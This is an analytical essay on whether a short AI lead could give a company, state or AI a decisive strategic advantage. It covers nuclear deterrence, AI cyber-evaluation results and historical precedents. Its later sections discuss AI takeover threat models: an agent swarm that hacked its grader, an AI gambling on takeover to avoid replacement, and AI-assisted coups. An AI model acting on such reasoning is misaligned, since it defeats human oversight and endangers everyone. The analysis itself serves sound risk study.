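Submarine-based nuclear weapons are generally considered the most likely to survive an attack. Submarines are hard to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works through seawater, and the sea's noise masks their sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another. Because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, an attacker would have to find them all at the same moment.

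AI could help find submarines by combining faint readings from thousands of sensors and noticing patterns that people miss, but someone would still have to build the sensors. Watching even part of an ocean would require an enormous number of underwater vehicles, and most of today's can't stay out for long. Rivals could sabotage the ones near their coasts, jam others and lay decoys. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

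A forecast of this kind is less reassuring if research speeds up tenfold, because 20 years of progress would then take two. A temporary advantage also has a precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a first strike. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

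The main uncertainty is whether the data that navies already collect contain recoverable traces of every submarine. If so, a superintelligence might extract them within days. Otherwise, the leader has to build better sensors, because no analysis can recover traces lost in noise.

### Finding mobile launchers

Missile trucks are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and it has many pictures of the trucks, including some from parades in Beijing. Current AI is good at recognising patterns in huge collections of data. At first the leader might need little new equipment, so the rival might not notice that anything had changed.

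But the rival can make the search harder without good AI of its own. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. Faster trucks would also help, because the leader would have to search a larger area. A cautious state could take these measures in advance, without knowing how well the leader can see. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites, although that would be very provocative.

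Better AI might see through camouflage netting and decoys. According to Lalwani, the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could also improve deception, perhaps enough to offset better detection. Improved deception would help a rival whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's more than a rival whose AI was years behind.

### Missile defence

A leader that couldn't destroy all the missiles on the ground might try to shoot down the rest in flight. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict their paths, help distinguish warheads from decoys, and design lighter interceptors.

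Building the interceptors would still be a huge project. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. However, Binder estimates that an automated economy would take two to four years to double for the first time, and other countries would see the factories and launch sites going up.

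Aschenbrenner also cites the "99%" success of Israel and its allies against an Iranian attack with about 300 missiles and drones. That rate is excellent against conventional explosives, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. If each interception has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of stopping all 300 is only 5%. A 90% chance of stopping them all would require a 99.965% success rate for each interception. Long-range missiles aimed at a whole continent are also much harder to stop than short-range rockets aimed at a small country.

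Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and missiles can come from unexpected directions or manoeuvre in flight. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield wouldn't stop. Cheap robot labour could change the economics if only one side had it, because a rival without robots might no longer be able to keep up. If both sides had it, decoys would get cheaper along with interceptors.

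### Disrupting command systems

A government can't retaliate if it doesn't know it is under attack or can't pass on the order. The American network that connects leaders to nuclear forces has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on such networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. These attacks require no factories, and he thinks the networks almost certainly have vulnerabilities. Even delaying retaliation might give the attacker time to destroy more of the weapons.

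AI would make less difference against the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground, because an attacker may know where they are and still be unable to destroy them. Governments also use several separate networks with different software, and parts of these networks may not be digital. Governments can have their own AI look for weaknesses. An intruder would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, and if the owner discovered the intrusion, it might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

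Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without orders from a living government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that the leadership was gone. An attacker that silenced the government would also have to defeat these arrangements, and might not know about all of them.

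### What AI can already break into

The best public evidence on autonomous hacking comes from Zero Energy, the simulated company network that AISI used to test OpenAI's Astra models in late 2026. As Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

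| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can get this rating if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

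The models were tested with safeguards disabled and no defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The result is even less informative about nuclear command networks, which have people guarding them, secret designs, and backups that an attacker would have to disable at the same time. Stealth would also matter far more, because one alert could ruin the attack. The AI Security Institute noted in July 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. Breaking into one company within a day is also much easier than paralysing a country's armed forces in the half hour before its missiles can be launched.

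Other tests have had mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen, where AI agents that started at the edge of a network reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The agents also moved physical equipment, so unfamiliar machinery is not much protection in itself.

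These are tests of current AI, which is far from superintelligent, and hacking ability is rising quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that later models exceeded even the faster trend. Even if this year's AI fails to break into a network, a government can't assume the network is safe from next year's. It can, however, use this year's AI to find and repair many of the weaknesses first.

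### New kinds of weapon

A new weapon could defeat nuclear deterrence only if it prevented retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to invent weapons thousands of times more destructive than today's, but nuclear states can already destroy one another's cities, so greater destructive power wouldn't overcome deterrence. He also mentions engineered diseases and drones that threaten to kill every opposing leader. These could terrify a rival, but it could still retaliate, and it might delegate the decision to officers the leading state couldn't reach.

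Two of Aschenbrenner's suggestions would disable a rival's nuclear forces if they worked. One is to send millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage them. The leader would have to manufacture the drones and get them into a hostile country unnoticed, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how they would reach submarines at sea. The other is to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely, but he doesn't say how this could be done.

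Winter-Levy accepts that AI may invent methods nobody can anticipate, although it will have to obey the laws of physics. A rival can't prepare a specific defence against an unknown weapon, but it can keep nuclear weapons in silos, on trucks and on submarines, so that the leader would need either one invention that worked against all three or several inventions at once. No evidence supports a reliable estimate of how likely such inventions are. People who are confident that a superintelligence would or wouldn't find a way are mostly relying on their view of intelligence in general.

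### Why 95% success is not enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, mainly because a first strike has to be almost perfect (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours, 2026). If AI made a first strike 95% effective, 15 out of 300 warheads would survive. They point out that the remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States.

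If the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying them all falls quickly as the number of targets rises:

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Real targets aren't independent. A method that finds one submarine may find all the others of the same type, and a countermeasure that hides one may hide them all. A perfect strike is therefore more likely than the table implies, but so is one that misses a large part of the arsenal.

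The leader could also combine methods. If it destroyed 95% of the 300 warheads on the ground and shot down 90% of the rest, each warhead would have a 0.5% chance of reaching its target. On average 1.5 would get through, and there would be a 22% chance that none did. The leader would do far better than with either method alone, but it would probably still lose a city.

An attacker can't rehearse the operation on a rival's real submarines, and if it tests malware on a real command network, the rival may think that war has begun. It can rehearse in a simulation, but the simulation would be based on what it knows about systems that their owners keep secret. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe this strongly enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, knowing that a mistake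 could destroy the country.

Leaders might hold back even if they believed it, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. Winter-Levy also noted that the United States did not win in Vietnam or against the Taliban despite having far better technology.

Strategists disagree about whether a first strike must destroy a rival's entire arsenal to be useful. The prevailing academic view is that it makes little difference whether 100% or 10% of the arsenal survives, because either would be devastating. The US government has long favoured *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On this view, a state that could destroy most of a rival's arsenal could threaten war more credibly and get more of what it wanted. AI could therefore give the leading state a real gain in power without making a perfect strike possible, though that gain would fall well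 short of world domination.

Warnings that deterrence is about to fail predate today's AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars gave one in 2006 and repeated it 17 years later. Deterrence has held so far, but a state that merely fears losing its weapons may behave dangerously, for example by letting junior officers decide when to launch or by reacting to ambiguous signs of an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a rival has new abilities could push nuclear states towards this readiness to launch. A war could start this way even if no state had a decisive advantage, and it would not give any state one.

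### How large a lead it would take

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any level of AI would give its owner control over anyone one level behind, though people who want to race usually imagine that one would. AI at level 30 might defeat a country with AI at level 15 but not one at level 29, because a rival only slightly behind has nearly the same weapons and defences. They also think military strength may depend on large numbers of weapons, which the leader has to manufacture, and on overcoming nuclear deterrence, which may take a very large lead.

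The levels are only an illustration, but they allow a comparison of the disagreement with current rates of progress. If each level is a doubling of capability, a lead of 15 levels takes four and a half years to build at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and a three-month lead is less than one level. Capability would have to double every six days for a three-month lead to equal 15 levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a software feedback loop might produce leads this large, but they think rivals could still close the gap by stealing the model, or stop the leader with sabotage or an attack.

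The argument is weakest where a small difference in AI decides the result, as it did on AISI's network. If a certain level of AI were enough to find every submarine, a leader at that level could find them all even if the rival were only one level behind. But there would have to be such a threshold for every part of the rival's arsenal, and the leader would have to pass all of them before the rival reached the level needed to protect any one part.

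### Deterrence in a fast takeoff

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument relies heavily on countermeasures, which take time. Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, those states' weapons will be vulnerable for periods. Lalwani said that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

A leader in a fast takeoff might also keep its advantage secret. Other countries would notice millions of sensors in the ocean, but not a program that suddenly let the leader make sense of data it had been collecting for years. They might not start to hide their weapons better until the leader could already find them.

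Superintelligence might also reduce the uncertainty that is supposed to restrain the leader. The leader would be more likely to believe an AI's claims about submarines if it had been right about thousands of other hidden things. The AI could also run far more detailed simulations than human planners and estimate more accurately how often those simulations are wrong, but they would still omit any backup system the AI had not discovered.

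Winter-Levy also argues that governments take much longer to change their plans, test new systems and decide to act than researchers take to make a breakthrough. This is persuasive if a president and generals have to approve the attack. The delay offers little protection against an AI acting for itself, because it wouldn't need their approval. The threat of a nuclear strike might still deter such an AI if it needed data centres and power stations that the strike would destroy.

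Rivals can make some of their preparations before the takeoff. A government worried about AI can keep more submarines at sea and hide more launchers now. Submarines can stay submerged for months, so some of those at sea at the start of a three-month window could still be there at the end. Their commanders may already have instructions for what to do if their country is destroyed.

Aschenbrenner's argument therefore faces a difficulty whether the lead is long or short. A leader two or three years ahead might have time to build sensors, drones and interceptors, but Katzke and Futerman object that rivals would have the same time to see them and respond. A leader three months ahead could act by surprise but would have to rely mostly on hacking and better analysis of existing data. Those may be enough to blind a rival or interrupt its orders, but the rival would still have its missiles, so the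 leader would have to disarm it before its communications recovered.

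## What past technological leads achieved

No technological lead has given anyone control of the whole world, but some have given small groups control of empires. People on both sides of the argument cite this history. The usual comparison is with the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly look to that period for lessons about superintelligence.

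### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Dialogue Review describes the four years in between as an American opportunity to create a singleton. One option Americans discussed was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and, if necessary, strike first. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack as soon as possible. A reader of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong post, quoted him as saying, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" He believed that war was inevitable once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal, and that it would then be far more destructive.

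For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs for such a war. In September 1945, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon Estimated That 204 Atomic Bombs Could Destroy The Soviet Union*, military planners wanted 204 bombs for 66 Soviet cities, or between one and six for each. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the number excessive. The Department of Energy (1993) published the official size of the arsenal in those years, and Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures:

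| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

By the official count, the United States didn't have 204 bombs until 1950, after its monopoly had ended. Early in 1947 it probably had parts for only seven, none fully assembled. Hardly anyone knew how few bombs there were. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Most people who argued for or against a preventive war therefore couldn't have known whether the United States could fight one.

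The bombs also had to reach their targets. The first aircraft to carry them, the B-29, was a propeller bomber that held one bomb at a time (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Several commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* doubted that many B-29s would have got past the jet fighters of the late 1940s.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), written by a committee of American officers in May 1949, assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, assuming every bomb got through. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another four million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite about ten times as many deaths. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender. It expected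 most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight, and it thought the army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although it would later run short of fuel.

Harmon and colleagues judged that the US monopoly on the atomic bomb was a great military advantage but not decisive by itself. They still wanted to use the bomb early in any war with the Soviet Union, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

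So the United States may have held back partly because it couldn't have succeeded, which complicates Bostrom's use of the monopoly as an example of restraint. Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He thought that the United States probably did have a decisive advantage, and could for instance have stopped the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons, but chose not to use it. Others replied that the Soviet weapons programme was spread across secret sites, and that the United States would have disarmed itself by using all its bombs in a first strike. One commenter added that some American planners had expected the monopoly to last 10 to 20 years, which would have given them little reason to hurry. A leader in AI could also overestimate how long its lead will last, and miss its chance to use it.

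The American arsenal kept growing after the Soviet test, to 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952. The United States may therefore have been better able to defeat the Soviet Union in the early 1950s than when it was the only nuclear power. But Norris writes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, including the hydrogen bomb, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy.

The American nuclear lead suggests that a lead of months would achieve little if the leader has to manufacture its weapons. At the end of 1945, five months after the first test, the United States had between two and six bombs. The example is less relevant if the weapon is software. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* rejected the nuclear analogy because mass-producing bombs takes years, while copying a program takes almost no time. The leader would still need chips to run the copies, but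 it would probably already have them.

### How soon the second country caught up

Bostrom's range for time leads, a few months to a few years, comes from past races for strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons and space flight. The dates of four famous races between the United States and the Soviet Union give an idea of the range:

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
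| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

None of these leads brought world domination, and the two in space brought little besides prestige. The gaps measure the time between one country's success and the other's, so they don't show when either country had enough of the technology to use it on a large scale.

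Other countries took much longer. China first put a person in orbit in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. A country can therefore be decades ahead of almost everyone and still have an equal. For a decisive strategic advantage, it must be far ahead of its nearest rival, and in these races the nearest rival was rich, frightened and already working on the same technology. The leading AI companies today also have rich rivals working on the same technology, though those rivals may not be frightened.

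### The Gulf War

The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had a much longer lead over its opponent, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years in *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but the coalition drove it out of Kuwait with about five weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting, and lost very few soldiers.

The coalition had other advantages besides technology. Its forces had years of practice with their weapons, and the open desert gave Iraqi tanks few places to hide. The coalition also spent more than five months moving hundreds of thousands of troops to the region, and Iraq did little to stop them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it.

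The victory was also limited. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States overthrew him in 2003, defeating his army within weeks, but then spent years fighting insurgents. Its long lead in weapons was much less useful for governing Iraq than for destroying the Iraqi army.

The coalition's armies also already had the weapons that gave them their lead. A leader in AI with a three-month window would have to invent its weapons and get them to its troops in that time.

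### Is a thirty-year lead decisive?

Kokotajlo bases his argument for a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff on the industrial era, when he considers a thirty-year lead decisive. Before industrialization, thirty years would have mattered far less, because an army in 1230 had much the same weapons as an army in 1200. If faster progress shortened the lead needed for a decisive advantage once, it could do so again, perhaps to a few months.

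Kokotajlo's best evidence comes from ships and aircraft. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships made the finest fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860 and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he meant that one ship of the new type could beat an entire fleet of the old. He thought that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer side could keep shooting down planes until it ran out of ammunition.

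In practice nobody got far enough ahead of a major rival to try this. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, the *Gloire*, in November 1859. A ten-year lead might have given France control of the sea, but Britain launched a larger ironclad, the *Warrior*, 13 months later.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post also challenged his main example, the German army of 1939 sent back to 1910. The commenter objected that the army's tanks would win every battle until they ran out of petrol, but the army would soon collapse because the world of 1910 couldn't supply it. Germany in 1939 depended on imports, including goods from the Soviet Union, and didn't have the fuel and ammunition to finish conquering Western Europe. The factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality.

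Kokotajlo answered that Germany would conquer Western Europe first and use the industry it found there, or else reorganise its own economy within a year or two. When the commenter repeated that the reserves were too small and the captured factories too primitive, he conceded that this might be right and called himself "just an armchair general". The thirty-year lead would still have value, since an army that wins every battle for some months could do a great deal, but a lead in weapons is worth less if the surrounding economy can't keep them running. A leader in AI would have this problem if it designed weapons that needed materials or parts nobody yet made, but not if it used its AI to run hacking tools or existing drones.

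### Britain's industrial rise

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and by Davidson's figures its share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. It also acquired the largest empire in history, conquering many countries that had not industrialised, but it never came close to ruling France, Germany, Russia or the United States.

Kokotajlo thinks that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not opposed it. This supports his view that a large lead is decisive against those far behind. It is also a reason to expect several winners, since the leading countries checked one another throughout the period.

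He also recalled that England passed laws against exporting its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo considers an entire economy much leakier than an AI project. This is probably true when the company running the project keeps its methods to itself, but it is less true when the company sells its best model to the public.

Britain's rise was also slow. An eightfold increase over 400 years, if steady, would have raised Britain's share by about 14% every 25 years. A leader that repeated this performance 100 times as fast would therefore raise its share by only about 14% in three months. However, Britain's actual rise was uneven, and a software explosion could be far more abrupt than industrialisation.

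Converting thirty years to a few months would help a leader only if its time lead didn't shrink at the same rate. Kokotajlo later found that his model was mistaken on this point.

### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru suggest that a leader might not need such a large technological advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec empire's capital, a city of over 200,000 people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the even larger Inca empire, ambushed the emperor at their first meeting and took him hostage.

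Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with a tiny share of its resources, little knowledge of the place and better, but not vastly better, technology. He thought an AI might therefore take over with only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and persuasion, without inventing anything like self-copying machines.

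The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local allies and epidemics. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Smallpox had killed millions the year before. More than half of the Spaniards in the conquest died. The Incas had also suffered an epidemic, which probably killed their emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Several peoples under Inca rule joined Pizarro.

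When a member of Grace's reading group offered the conquests as an example of decisive strategic advantage, others objected that diseases and allies had helped the conquerors. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took its advice, with the AI somehow in charge at the end. This is a good answer about allies, but it makes the outcome depend on whether people are divided and willing to trust the AI, which has little to do with the length of anyone's lead.

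Historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered. Matthew Restall thinks they helped the Spaniards survive until allies and reinforcements arrived, but were not enough for conquest. Douglas Daniel found that Spanish infantry tactics and cavalry were critical to the victory over the Aztecs. Kokotajlo doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised conquest elsewhere and their opponents had never faced anything like it.

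Kokotajlo at first accepted that disease mattered enough to limit his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this concession after reading three long history books, and repeated in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

Kokotajlo's third case supports him better on this point. Afonso de Albuquerque set out in 1506 to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war weakened his opponents, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. He took several of the ports, again with local allies. But he was trying to take only ports rather than whole empires, and he didn't get all of them. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed that year.

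The conquests are hard to apply to a lead of months because the conquerors had no rival close behind them in technology. The Aztecs had no iron, which Old World armies had used for more than two thousand years, and they could not have learned to build ocean-going ships or cast cannon before the war was over. In the summer of 1520 they drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed many of his men. He spent most of the next year gathering allies and building boats before he returned and won. A leader three months ahead would not have a year to recover from such a defeat. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in a day, but the Spanish did not finish conquering the Incas until 1572.

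### What dramatic cases can prove

Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that he had picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso to suit his conclusion, since people remember Cortés because he won. He answered that three such conquests from one small region in one period could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. He had also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case must exist, and found Afonso only when he looked for one.

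That prediction is some evidence, but he was looking for another success, and failures are also easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528. He landed with about 300 men, and four survived. His men had much the same weapons as Cortés's and came from the same country, so those advantages did not guarantee success.

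The conquest of Mexico is a single case, but it proves that a small group can overthrow a large empire. Neither it nor the nuclear monopoly shows how often small groups succeed. To estimate that, we would need to choose cases by the size of the lead, without knowing how they turned out.

The four races in the table come closer to this, since people list the first satellite for reasons other than any conquest it made possible. None of the four leads brought domination, but four is a very small sample. Even if a third of such leads were decisive, four in a row would fail to bring domination about one time in five. The four cases also aren't independent, because the same two countries ran all four races and each had nuclear weapons for most of the period.

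A longer list of past leads would give a better estimate for ordinary technologies. It would help less with superintelligence, because it would include no case where the leader's invention did the research for the next one, or where a few months brought decades of progress. Short leads over a capable rival have not been decisive in the past, and people who expect AI to advance at roughly its present speed have good reason to rely on that record. Those who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that no leader in the record was thirty years ahead of its nearest rival.

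## Who could hold the advantage, and how rivals would respond

The leaders in the historical record were governments, or adventurers acting in a government's name. The leader in AI could be a company, a state, a coalition of states or an AI system acting for itself. The sixth premise, that the leader would be able and willing to use its advantage, may be true of only some of them.

### A company against the world

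Paul Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to dominate the world, because a company is tiny by comparison. In the discussion below Grace's notes, he added that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. In 2014 that fraction would have been about an eighth. After a 1,000-fold gain, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

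A commenter replied that a project needn't outproduce the world and could instead concentrate on a small but crucial part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war. He thought that if a firm came to dominate the economy, others would be more likely to seize its assets by force than to let it take theirs.

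He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, partly because the change would have to take people by surprise. That is harder now that the White House has an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei (2026) cites in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

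Christiano came to agree that a major power could pull ahead, but he still doubted that a company could. Those doubts matter less if a company can take control of a state. Whoever controlled the American government would start with a huge economy and the world's most powerful armed forces. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat other countries' armies would also give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Those people might be a company's executives, the head of a government project or part of the security services.

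Researchers at Forethought have studied how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI that does their work could remove this check. The researchers worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A loyal AI is most useful for a coup once the army and civil service have handed their work over to it. If that takes years, a company with a three-month window would have to rely on its exclusive access to its AI, using it for hacking, blackmail or persuasion. A head of government has an easier start because the army already obeys their orders. Katzke and Futerman suggest building AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order.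 But they doubt that a project in a race would have time to do this properly.

### States and coalitions

States have armies and taxes, but companies have most of the knowledge of how to build the best AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes private labs as indispensable partners to states and says the labs increasingly rival states in power and reach. He advises American officials to build strong relationships with the labs and warns them that overstepping would slow innovation.

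A government could take over the leading project. Bostrom expected that large powers might do so if they foresaw an intelligence explosion. He noted that they could nationalise the most successful projects more easily than they could ban all of them, since small secret projects are hard to find. Officials might miss the danger altogether if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. The leading project could lose much of its lead in a takeover. For example, a six-week halt would halve a three-month lead.

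A coalition of states could pool more computers and researchers than any of its members has, but its members would have to trust one another. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear technology under an international body connected to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused because it and its allies could be outvoted in that body. One of Grace's readers thought a shared AI project would be even more fragile, because a country leaving a shared nuclear project has to build its own reactors and obtain its own uranium, while one leaving a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. Leaving would be harder than that, since the country would also need enough chips to run and improve what it had stolen.

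### An AI system acting for itself

An AI that seeks power for itself doesn't need shareholders or ministers to agree. But a very capable AI is not necessarily a single actor, because its copies may work for many different owners, as Grace noted.

This reasoning depends on the copies doing what their owners want. Amodei described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance, though the damage was minimal. The incident is weak evidence about copies with different owners, but it suggests that agents can act together against their developer's wishes. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

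An AI might also need less of an advantage than people usually assume. Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a small edge in one crucial ability may be enough if attack is easier than defence, even if the AI doesn't surpass people at everything. In his example, an AI devastates human society with biological weapons, then uses drone factories it bought legally to take over what people have abandoned.

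Elsewhere Sotala uses a lower threshold, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe but may not be enough to take over the world. This threshold matters for safety because an AI could cause enormous harm, or extract concessions by threatening to, long before it could defeat every army.

The ability an AI needs to take over also depends on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might be willing to kill everyone. An AI whose goal is for people now alive to be happy would have to take over without many deaths, which is harder. Either one would have to keep its power stations running afterwards, so people have some protection as long as that requires human workers. A reader of Sotala's essay pointed out that this protection weakens as infrastructure becomes more automated.

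### Whether the holder would act

One of Bostrom's reasons why people might not use a decisive advantage, which one of Grace's readers stressed, is that they fear losing what they already have. If the United States in 1945 had been offered a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, it would probably have declined, though an AI that didn't mind risk might have accepted.

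Suppose an AI controls 1% of the world's resources, values every additional 1% equally, and would end up with everything if a takeover succeeded and nothing if it failed. On average, it would gain from any attempt with more than a 1% chance of success. Few people would take such a bet, because a second fortune is worth less to them than their first. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will value resources this way. But even a cautious AI has little to lose if it expects its developer to replace it next month. Sotala also thinks an AI that feared destruction might attack without being sure it could rebuild afterwards.

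A short lead, such as three months, also gives the leader a reason to act, because its follower will soon have the same AI and the same opportunity. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly seek security rather than conquest, but a government that wants only security might still disable the follower's project while it can, without having to rule anyone. Another of Grace's readers imagined a superintelligence that sabotages the hardware of dangerous projects and otherwise leaves people alone. Even so, the rivals would have lost their means of resisting it if it later made further demands.

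### Rivals combine

States that fall behind can share their technology with each other. Christiano expected wartime alliances to do this until at most a handful of factions remained. But a coalition might take too long to catch up. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, three followers that each have as much compute as the leader would together progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the leader's better AI did not speed up its research, they would need about four months to make up a three-month lead.

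Rivals would therefore have to join forces before the leader's window opened, when they would still be competitors and each might hope to become the leader itself.

### Sabotage as deterrence

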